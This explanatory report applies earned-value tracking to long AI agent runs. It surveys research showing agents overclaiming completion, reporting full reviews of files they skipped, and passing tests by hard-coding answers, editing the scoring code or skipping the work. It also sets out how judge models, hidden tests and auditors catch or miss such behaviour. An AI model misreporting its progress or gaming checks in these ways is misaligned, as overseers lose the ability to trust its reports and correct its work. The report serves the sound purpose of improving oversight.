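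The billing run had spent $3,600 by the end of day 3. If the agent still forecast a total of $5,000, this method would put the job at 72 percent complete with a CPI of 1.00. A forecast of $6,000 would put it at 60 percent with a CPI of 0.83. Based on the finished packages, the job was 48 percent complete. The method gives that figure only if the forecast is $7,500, and the overseer would have to count the finished packages to arrive at that forecast.

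A progress bar makes the same error if it counts steps or divides the tokens used (the small units of text by which providers bill model use) by an expected total. A bar based on elapsed time is a form of level of effort.

Agents' forecasts of their own token use are also poor. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem, although the highest of the four totals was typically about twice the lowest. The runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files more often, and accuracy leveled off as token use rose. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low, so a progress bar based on them would overstate how much of the work was done.

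In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) cut the median error in predicted cost from 161 to 36 percent by using one trial run that cost 11 cents. The study covered one model on five tasks, and the model solved four of them at least 98 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting costs for an agent that may never finish.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 harder tasks for up to three hours each. The first hour accounted for 18 percent of the spending and 58 percent of the solutions, while the third accounted for 51 percent of the spending and 21 percent of the solutions. These costs ignore discounts for text the model has already processed, which exaggerates the imbalance. But 83 to 99 percent of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved, where a progress bar based on spending could still have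 reached 100 percent.

### Matching package size to the review

Strict rules can hide progress. If the billing job were five packages of $1,000, each planned to take a day, the 0/100 rule would show no progress until the first one passed its tests, so an overseer checking every hour could not tell a working agent from a stuck one. This is why GAO restricts 0/100 to packages that start and end within one reporting period.

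One package per review period is still too few, because an agent that is working well will sometimes take longer than planned and finish none. If packages finish at random times, at an average of *n* per period, the chance that none finishes in a given period is roughly *e* to the power −*n*. That is 37 percent for one package, 5 percent for three and 0.2 percent for six. Real finishing times are not completely random, but these figures are a reasonable guide.

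| Review | Suggested time between completions | Planned completions per review | Budget for each on the billing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 15 to 20 minutes | 3 to 4 | $10 to $14 |
| Daily | 1 to 4 hours | 6 to 24 | $42 to $167 |

The billing packages, planned at 72 minutes each, suit a daily review. They are too large for an hourly review, since about 43 percent of hours would show no completed package even with the agent on plan. Making them smaller would leave pieces that nobody could compare with an invoice. CMS suggests that when small packages become a burden to track, managers combine them into a longer one and treat each former package as a weighted milestone. With the three milestones described above, the agent would reach one about every 24 minutes, and about 8 percent of hours would pass without one. A fourth milestone would reduce that to 4 percent.

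The overseer can check work on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the agent to announce a milestone. Li and colleagues ran their checks every 30 minutes, separately from the agent's own processes. The average score rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. Later checks could also remove credit for work the agent had since damaged.

### Partial credit in agent benchmarks

Designers of agent benchmarks face the same choice between crediting finished work and crediting progress. The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted milestones. Each subtask gets a weight and a score between 0 and 1, and the task's score is the weighted average of its subtask scores. About 63 percent of runs earned partial credit but would have failed a pass/fail test. Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, compared with 50 that passed.

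*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark set in a simulated software company, withholds half the credit until the agent passes every checkpoint. The score is 0.5 × points earned ÷ total points, plus 0.5 if the task is complete. A $50 billing package with four of five equal milestones done would earn $20 under this rule and $40 under ordinary weighted milestones. The best agent's average score of 39.3 percent implies that it earned about 48 percent of the checkpoint points.

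*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, bases 50 to 60 percent of the score for its single-turn tasks on the main decision and the required actions, so an agent gets limited credit for tidy work if the main decision is wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), which tests agents on desktop software, replaced its predecessor's pass/fail scoring with checkpoints, averaging 27 per task. Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that missed only a final verification step got the same score as one that did nothing.

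| Benchmark and best agent | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | 42.9% | 69% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 have since had successors, but the gap between the partial-credit and completion columns matters more here than the scores themselves. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5 percent in partial credit, only about five points behind Claude Opus 4.8, but it completed 13.0 percent of tasks, compared with 20.6 percent for Claude. On the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, none of the plotted models completed any, though partial scores stayed high. An overseer who saw only partial credit would have had little sign that the models were finishing none of these tasks.

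Hong and colleagues went back to all-or-nothing scoring for the behavior tests in their migrations, reasoning that a library that fails once in a thousand calls is not a safe replacement. Of the 340 runs in which the agent actually migrated the software, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the checks, but only 26 percent passed them all. At 99 percent accuracy, a company that sends 200,000 invoices a month would send 2,000 wrong ones.

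For the billing job, this favors crediting a package's $50 only once it passes every test, and reporting milestone credit on a separate line. The ten packages would then have $200 in earned credit and $105 in provisional credit, and only the $200 would count toward CPI.

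## How far to believe the agent's own progress reports

The count of 48 finished packages at the end of day 3 comes from the agent itself, so the overseer needs to know how often such counts are wrong and whether they tend to be too high or too low. Researchers asked the same question about human project managers long before they could ask it about agents.

### Error and bias in human reports

A manager may misjudge how much of the work is done, or may judge it correctly and report something rosier. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (Snow and Keil, 2002) calls the misjudgment "error", the slanting of the report "bias", and their combined effect "distortion". Suppose a module is 60 percent complete. A manager who believes it is 70 percent complete and reports 80 percent adds ten points of error and ten of bias. A more cautious manager with the same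 mistaken belief might report 60 percent and be right by accident.

In Snow and Keil's probabilistic model, distortion could make the reported status very different from the true one, and its size depended heavily on the amount of bias. The model can't show how biased real managers are, but later studies give some idea. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes a review of the records of 56 experienced software project managers. They biased their reports 60 percent of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40 percent of all reports were slanted toward optimism. The sample is small and comes from one industry. The figures also measure how often managers slanted a report, not how far the reports were from the truth, and a report without bias can still contain an honest mistake.

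A 2009 survey of 561 information systems project managers found that their reporting depended on how much power the executive above them had, how much they trusted that executive and how well the executive communicated. Optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reporting, and better reporting went with better project performance. The survey can't show that honest reports improved the projects, since managers may find it easier to be honest about a project that is going well. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals working on government systems and found that biased reports were more likely on large, important projects with weak controls.

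Checking can backfire with people. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes some projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and reported more defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the reporting worse. The researchers still recommend checking, and one of them, Ronald Thompson, told Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, that executives should "trust, but verify" by asking other people close to the project.

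An agent has no career to protect, so neither the human motives nor the 60 percent figure applies to it. The distinction between error and bias is still useful. An agent's report can be wrong because the agent never saw the relevant evidence, or it can contradict evidence in the agent's own records.

### Progress labels at each stage of a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) test agents' progress reports most directly, in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. They mostly used the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools serves a simulated customer. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state before looking at the agent's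 label. Before the agent acts, the state doesn't show whether the agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either label.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks rarely gave a label. The table shows the share of correct labels for five of the models that did give labels.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
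| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every message in JSON, which the original scoring program rejected, so it scored zero at every stage until the researchers removed the wrapper. They also removed it from GPT-5.6 Sol's messages, about a third of which had it. A harness that reads progress labels automatically could easily record nothing for the same reason, even from an agent whose labels were mostly right.

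The older models usually understated their progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong mid-task labels were for a stage that comes before any action. The rest were premature claims of completion. On the billing job, an agent making the more common error might convert half the customer records and still report that it is ready to start.

GPT-6 Astra got all 726 of its mid-task labels right, but in more than half of its labels after completion, it reported that there was work left. This may partly reflect how it interpreted "completed". It never used that label after handing a customer over to a human, even though the handover ended the task. On other tasks, it never used the label before the customer indicated that the problem was solved.

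These results rule out a fixed discount on agents' progress claims. If the billing agent holds back finished packages until someone confirms them, the true number could be 50 when it reports 48. An overseer who had read only the research on human managers might cut every claim by 20 percent, which would lower this one to about 38 and make the estimate worse. A correction fitted to GPT-5.5 would also be wrong for GPT-6 Astra, both in the middle of a task and at the end.

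Wrong labels also tended to occur in the same runs. For the three models with the steepest mid-task drop, every mid-task report was wrong in 44 to 67 percent of the runs that had at least two. Five consistent reports from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than one report from each of five runs.

### Attempts to improve the reports

Wang, Wang and Wu wrote 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support, because researchers can't choose when a report falls due in a natural conversation. The researchers stopped each scenario at five fixed points. At four, the model should have given a report, and at the fifth it should have called a tool without reporting. In six of the seven models, correct reports were 29 to 89 percentage points less common before the end of the task than at the end. The models mostly failed by leaving out the report or taking the next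 action instead. Wrong labels were less common than on τ²-bench, so an overseer may have to deal with missing reports as well as false ones.

None of the simple remedies worked well:

- **Giving the model the correct stage.** For the six models with a clear gap, this could have closed at most a sixth of it.
- **Adding a reminder just before the answer.** The largest gain was 9.3 points. Models left out fewer reports, but in about half the cases where an action was available, they still acted instead of reporting.
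- **Turning on reasoning.** On the four models where the researchers could confirm the change, correct reporting before the end moved by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

When models had left out the label, asking them a separate question got the correct stage 98 percent of the time, though the correct answer was the same in every case. Models that had wrongly reported completion answered "completed" again all 820 times the researchers repeated the question. An overseer can therefore use a follow-up question to fill a gap in the log, but not to verify a claim that the work is complete.

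Reports could also change when progress had not. In one experiment, the researchers removed the tool needed for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent of responses across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. On the billing job, an agent that lost access to the customer database might report the conversion package as complete, which would add $50 to claimed earned value for unfinished work.

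The reliability of an agent's progress report matters most when the harness uses it to decide whether to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on some signal from the model to make that decision. The researchers tried a harness that ended the session whenever a required label was missing. It cut off 22.7 percent of runs because of a missing label, and only 1.6 percent because the model claimed completion too early. It finished 40.8 percent of tasks, compared with 53.8 percent for a harness that ignored labels and returned control to the user when the model stopped calling tools. The two harnesses also gave the model different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

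These experiments all concern stage labels on short tasks. The scripted test produced tens of thousands of reports, but they came from repeating the same 12 scenarios. Nobody asked an agent for a percentage on the third day of a run. Counting finished packages might be easier than choosing a stage label, because the agent can read the count from a file, or harder, because the file may contain mistakes from sessions the agent no longer remembers. In a pilot by Park and Choi, cited by Wang, Wang and Wu, a long-running agent claimed improvement in every cycle, but most cycles brought no measured gain.

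### Confidence in success

An overseer could instead ask how likely the agent is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks, using three models that now have successors. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run the tests.

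| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | A quarter of the way through | Three quarters of the way through | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. They also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, giving the successful attempt a higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Estimates made before the work did slightly better on this measure in all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent gives too much weight to how plausible a solution looks.

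Confidence fell during the run by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning. Claude's average estimate fell below its real success rate, so discounting it for overconfidence would have made it less accurate.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the overestimate by 13 to 15 points. It also raised the cost per review from 23 to 52 cents. For GPT, the estimates fell equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so the overseer could have done better by correcting the original estimates statistically. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more for incorrect solutions, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure of the difference.

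A statistical correction can fix the average without making individual estimates informative. If an agent estimates a 73 percent chance of success for nearly every work package but succeeds 35 percent of the time, the overseer can replace every 73 with 35 and still not know which package to check first. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence was again too high under all three methods tested, but it was useful for ranking cases.

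The wording of the question also matters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole run succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. That differs from asking whether the latest step was right, because a long task can have many acceptable next steps. For a billing package, the overseer should ask how likely its invoices are to match the old ones. The paper also separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the run has progressed. A score that mixes easy and hard packages can make an agent look perceptive when it has only recognized that tax rules are harder than folders.

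Coding agents may be especially likely to miss their own mistakes in business work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Bad field names and malformed requests produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually did not. In one task, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge and wrote working code to put them there. The billing agent is in a similar position, since a missing library will stop the program but a late fee calculated from the wrong date will not.

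### False claims of completion

When an agent fails, it often reports success. Advani (2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, which may explain the difference. Wang, Wang and Wu's main results come from the same telecom tasks, so those results may understate how often agents claim completion too soon in other domains.

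Those percentages are shares of failed runs. An overseer who reads "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false, which also depends on how often agents succeed. Advani's runs included 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success. If every successful agent reported its success, 7 percent of the claims were false, and if some didn't, the share was higher.

That share was much higher in a test of long, tedious work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the researchers checked the log of each run to see which ones the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. The researchers had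 also planted defects in the files.

| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

At least 53 percent of the explicit claims of a full review were false, even assuming that every agent that opened all the files made such a claim. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but readers of their reports knew that the review was incomplete.

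Among reviews that skipped files, 59 percent were misleading for the best model and 96 percent for the worst. Within a model family, the more capable models' reviews were no less likely to be misleading when they skipped files. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

These errors come close to bias in Snow and Keil's sense, because the agent had access to the log of what it had read. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward a convincing report as much as finished work. OpenAI has said something similar about false claims by its older model o3. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates may be higher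 than in everyday use.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37 percent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in company projects.

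Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. In 69 percent of them, the agent overstated what it had accomplished, often after doing substantial real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had sent them to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. Such mistakes are hard to catch from the report alone because the tests and the health check did pass.

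For a billing package, an overseer can use these cases to ask whether the tests ran on the current version of the module, whether they covered accounts with suspended contracts as well as ordinary ones, and whether the code is where the next package needs it. The overseer will still miss some false claims, because finished work can contain faults that nobody has found yet.

### Keeping an error rate for each model and stage

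Since error rates vary so much, an overseer has to measure them on the work at hand. The harness can log every progress claim with the package, the model version, the stage of the run, the agent's wording and any confidence it states. Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything left unverified. For example, "Late fees match on 500 ordinary accounts in the current version; suspended accounts not tested" is much easier to check than "late fees done".

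The overseer then picks some of the claims at random and checks them with tests the agent does not control. The sample should include a few packages the agent has not claimed, or the overseer will never notice a model that understates its progress. If the agent claims *C* packages and leaves *U* unclaimed, the estimated number finished is

*C* × (1 − *f*) + *U* × *g*

where *f* is the share of checked claims that turned out to be false and *g* is the share of checked unclaimed packages that turned out to be finished.

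Suppose that at the end of day 3 the billing company checks 12 of the 48 claimed packages and two fail. It also checks several unclaimed packages and finds none finished. Then *f* is 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent, *g* is zero, and the estimate is 40 finished packages. Earned value falls from $2,400 to $2,000, and CPI falls from 0.67 to 0.56.

With only twelve checks, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false claims runs from about 5 to 45 percent, so anywhere from 26 to 46 of the 48 packages could be finished. If the tests are automatic and cheap, the company should run them on all 48. Sampling suits expensive checks, such as having an accountant go through the invoices by hand. Even after 30 checks without a failure, the true error rate could still be about 10 percent.

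The log becomes more useful over several runs. The overseer can keep separate rates for the early, middle and late parts of a run, and should start new ones when the model changes, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly opposite weaknesses. Because errors cluster within runs, ten checks spread over five runs provide more information than ten from one. If a category has only a few checks, the model's overall rate is safer to use.

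The overseer should check some claims every time, such as the claim about the shared currency library that most other modules need. These compulsory checks should be left out of the error rate, because they would skew it toward the kinds of package checked most.

The same log should record the agent's stated confidence in each package. If packages given 90 percent confidence pass 60 percent of the time and those given 70 percent pass 40 percent, the overseer can check the lower-confidence packages first. If both groups pass half the time, the confidence figure is worthless and the harness can stop collecting it.

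Software can help choose what to check. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60 percent when given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. Because the detector still missed some, the random sample should include claims that it accepted.

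Yang and colleagues warn against using such a detector carelessly in training, because an agent might learn to write reports that get past it. An agent that did so would be the closest counterpart to the human teams whose reporting got worse under audit.

An error rate can correct the total, but it doesn't show which packages are bad. If the billing company estimates that eight of the 48 claims are false and has found two of them, about six more are among the 36 it has not checked. The agent will keep building on those packages on day 4, so the company should first test any of the 36 that the day's work depends on.

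## Checking progress outside the agent's account

Suppose the billing agent finishes all 100 packages and each one passes its tests. Earned value is $5,000, and the job is 100 percent complete. Then the company runs its monthly billing on the new software, which takes 14 hours to produce 200,000 invoices, but the servers are free for only six hours a night. None of the tests measured how fast the whole system runs, so the problem never affected earned value.

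Earned value measures how much of the planned work is done, whether or not the product does its job. The Pentagon acknowledged this weakness in a 2009 report to Congress, cited in *Integrating Systems Engineering with Earned Value Management* (Solomon, 2012). It warned that programs could report 100 percent of earned value while they were behind on validating requirements, meeting weight targets or delivering software that met its requirements.

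### Measuring the product as well as the work

The traditional remedy is a technical performance measure, which tracks how well the product itself meets a requirement. Typical examples are weight, range, power and response time. Engineers set a final target and planned values for earlier dates, with a tolerance around each. They compare the plan with results from tests or prototypes.

For the billing software, one such measure is the time it takes to bill 10,000 accounts. To fit 200,000 invoices into six hours, the new program has to do this in 18 minutes. The company might plan for 30 minutes by the end of day 3 and 18 by the end of day 5. If it took 42 minutes on day 3, the company would know two days before the deadline that the full run would take 14 hours at that speed, even if every package were on schedule.

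Solomon also wants to reduce earned value when the product misses a technical target. In one example, engineers must produce 50 drawings of an equipment enclosure, with a budget of 40 hours each. By the end of May they have finished 49, which earns 1,960 of the 2,000 hours. But the enclosure weighs 7 pounds, and the limit is 6. The engineers can fix this by switching from aluminum to a magnesium alloy and reworking 15 drawings, which will take a month and a half. At the planned rate of 400 hours a month, that is 600 hours of work. Solomon subtracts those hours from the earned value, which leaves 1,360 and lowers SPI from 0.98 to 0.68.

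Solomon applies the same principle to postponed features. If a software release meets only 90 of its 100 requirements, it should earn 90 percent of its budget. The other 10 percent moves to the first month of the next release, so the delay stays visible. He cites a 2008 GAO report on the US Missile Defense Agency, which did not track the cost of work it moved from one stage to the next, so the first stage looked cheaper than it was and the next looked more expensive. A billing agent could misstate its progress in the same way by marking the late-payment module complete and leaving suspended accounts for a later package.

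Solomon helped develop the first earned value standard, according to the author's note to Solomon (2025), an article in *Defense Acquisition* magazine. In Solomon (2005), he criticized the standard for measuring the quantity of work and leaving quality and technical content to be "controlled by other means". The standard's wording also let contractors use other indicators of progress instead of technical goals.

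SAE International's *Earned Value Management Systems* (2026), the latest revision of the standard, still treats systems engineering as a separate, complementary system that often interfaces with earned value. Humphreys & Associates, a consultancy, believes the revision leaves the requirements generally unchanged.

Solomon says most practitioners and the agency that oversees Pentagon contracts object to his subtraction. They believe it is wrong to take back earned value because the standard restricts retroactive changes. That restriction makes it harder for contractors to alter embarrassing records. Solomon replies that the same guideline allows adjustments that make the measurements more accurate. GAO wants measures of completion to be integrated with technical performance measures, and its *Contract Performance Reports* advises managers to do the same with cost and schedule data. An overseer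 could follow that advice by reporting the figures side by side.

For an agent run, separate figures for finished work and product performance are easier to interpret. Solomon's 600 hours are a forecast of how long a repair will take. If earned value includes that forecast, a reader can't tell whether the agent has finished too few packages or built a product that runs too slowly. But if a package later fails its own test, the overseer should subtract its $50 from earned value, because the package had to pass that test to earn the $50.

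### An agent under three evaluators

Technical measurement requires running the product. Having a second model read the agent's work is often easier, and might make the measurement unnecessary if that model is good enough. Park and Choi (2026) tested this idea in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a web application's signup pages to get more visitors to sign up.

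A simulator stood in for the visitors. It calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent had no access to the simulator, which Park and Choi confirmed before every run by having the agent try to fetch a secret string from it.

In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The harness undid rejected changes. The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same across versions, but the evaluator's source of information varied. Each version ran three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

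| What the evaluator relied on | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that lowered signups | Average signups at the peak | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 of 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the text, the changes and its past verdicts | 9 of 18 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

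The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56 percent of them, signups stayed the same or fell.

In one run that relied on the agent's own account, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, wrote a better headline with a clear button, and then dropped a verification step. When it went on to add customer testimonials and other standard marketing devices, signups fell to 91, but the run's own record showed six improvements in a row.

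The judge model had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions, but it had no access to the signups. Of the changes it accepted, 44 percent were regressions, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23. It also rejected two rewrites, which would have added 15 and 16 signups, because it suspected they had broken links. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but it had no information about how much page size mattered to visitors.

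The judge's disadvantage disappeared when the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. In Park and Choi's second task, the page had to meet five stated requirements, such as an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unproductive changes. An evaluator that relied on the agent's account accepted every change again. Half of those changes were unproductive, but they were harmless additions to a page that already met the requirements.

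In another variant of the signup task, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change, not the number of signups. It averaged 110 signups, close to the 113 it reached when it saw the number. The measurement therefore seems to have helped mainly by blocking bad changes.

This is a pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and three runs of each version. The 44 percent is four changes out of nine, and the 38 percent is three out of eight. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. The original counted only accepted changes that had no effect, and under it all three evaluators scored zero on the signup task, because every bad change they accepted did harm.

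The researchers also decided how strongly the simulated visitors reacted to each feature. If testimonials had attracted visitors, the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi respond that plausible ideas also fail with real visitors, about two thirds of the time by some reports.

The simulator was also flawed, as it credited the removal of an email verification step with seven extra signups. The judge rejected that change because it would only bring in more unverified signups, and the experiment counted this sensible decision as an error.

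The billing job is more like the page with five requirements, because the old program supplies the right answers. A judge model could do well on it, but only if it is given the invoices from both programs. If it is given only the agent's statement that the invoices match, it has as little evidence as it had about the signups.

### A ladder of checks

An overseer can choose among six checks, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the hardest to fool.

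| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | Almost nothing | Anything the agent skipped, misjudged or forgot |
| A second model that reads the transcript | Some model time | Facts that never entered the transcript |
| Tests the agent can see | Writing the tests, then a little computing time | Code that fits only the tested cases |
| Tests the agent cannot see | The same, plus keeping the tests out of reach | Needs that nobody thought to test |
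| A clean rebuild | Minutes to hours of machine time | Software that is complete but wrong |
| A measured effect in the world | Days or weeks of waiting, and some risk to customers | Goals the measurement leaves out, and changes with other causes |

A completion message may not come from the agent. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An overseer should check that a completion message came from the model before counting it as the agent's claim.

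Reading the transcript is worthwhile because it often contains evidence of a mistake. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined closely, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A second model that had no part in the plan might catch what the working agents missed, and in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment a review cost only 23 to 52 cents. But model judges also miss a lot. Park and Choi report that Advani tried five judges with five different prompts, and no combination reliably detected false claims of success.

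Problems must also be corrected once they are noticed. In 31 percent of the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged something wrong, but no response removed the faulty state. When a billing package fails a check, the harness should take back the package's $50 and reopen the package. Park and Choi's proposed design also saves each rejection in a file that the next session must read first.

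For a clean rebuild, the harness starts with an empty machine, installs only what the agent has delivered and runs the tests there. On the billing job, this would expose a module that works only because the agent left a corrected tax table in a temporary folder. It would also expose any module that still calls the old program, if that program isn't on the new machine. It is unclear how many faults a rebuild finds that hidden tests miss, but a rebuild doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and the harness could run one every night.

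The company could measure a real-world effect by billing 2,000 customers with the new program and counting the complaints. If 1 percent of customers normally complain, it should expect about 20 complaints, but anything from 11 to 29 could be chance, so a fault that caused five more would be hard to detect. Park and Choi's simulator gave instant results without this noise. In real use, noise can hide a gain, so their strict rule of accepting only measured gains would reject some good changes.

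### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent that can read its tests can see exactly what it has to satisfy. The billing agent could pass the late-payment test by storing the correct fee for each of the 500 test accounts, but the module then couldn't calculate the fee for any other account.

SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures this problem by giving coding agents one set of tests and holding back another. Park and Choi report that the difference between the two pass rates grew steeply as tasks got longer, which is a bad sign for runs of several days. The problem also appeared in 30 runs by Hong and colleagues, where agents preserved a program's behavior by skipping the migration. Agents that build machine-learning systems can even change the code that calculates their score. Atinafu and Cohen studied this in their benchmark RewardHackingAgents, and one defense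 they tested was locking that code.

EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, seems to suggest the opposite. A model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on coding tasks, and hidden tests added little. Park and Choi explain that such cheating is visible in the material the judge reads. Anyone who opens the late-payment module will notice a table of 500 stored fees. But if the module instead calculated fees correctly for those 500 accounts and wrongly for customers who changed plans mid-month, the code would look legitimate, and the overseer would have to test other customer accounts to find the mistake.

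The billing company can easily create hidden tests from the old program's records. After the agent submits a module, a script draws 500 accounts the agent hasn't seen and compares the module's fees with the recorded ones. If the module is right for 99 percent of the accounts the agent had seen and 91 percent of the new ones, the agent has probably fitted its code to the examples, even if it didn't intend to cheat.

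Hidden tests gradually become less useful if the agent gets detailed feedback from them. Park and Choi point out that an agent that receives an exact score every cycle could eventually work out what their simulator rewards. Reporting only whether a module passed reveals less, and the agent in their pilot did nearly as well with it. But a programmer usually needs to see a wrong invoice to find the bug, so the company can show the agent one failed account, move that account to the visible tests and draw a new one to replace it.

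### An auditor inside the harness

Ma and colleagues' LongHorizon-Harness system separates the manager, worker and auditor, and checks every subtask before the next one begins. The auditor is a model, but it inspects the files and applications directly instead of relying on a transcript.

The auditor starts each audit with a fresh context. It receives the acceptance criteria and the worker's report, but not the worker's transcript or reasoning. It can use the report to find the right files, but must then examine them itself. The worker has up to 30 minutes for a subtask, and the auditor has up to five minutes to check it.

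The auditor may inspect anything but must not make changes. The harness monitors the relevant files during the audit, and if any change, the manager cannot use that audit to mark the work complete. Without this rule, an auditor could fix a fault and then approve its own fix. The auditor reports whether the subtask is complete and, separately, whether it found signs of tampering or missing evidence. The manager closes an item only if the audit is clean.

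In one task, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the errors before and after the repair. Without the harness, it changed the spreadsheet before recording all the original errors, and scored 0.45 out of 1. With the harness, the missing record stayed on the manager's list, so the worker completed it before starting the repair. The auditor then checked all nine screenshots, and the run scored 0.87. If both programs use the same database, the billing company faces a similar risk and should save the old invoices before the agent changes any customer records.

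The harness's higher completion rates can't be credited to the audit alone. The auditor was also usually the same model as the worker, so both could misread a tax rule the same way. Comparing invoices from the two programs would expose that mistake.

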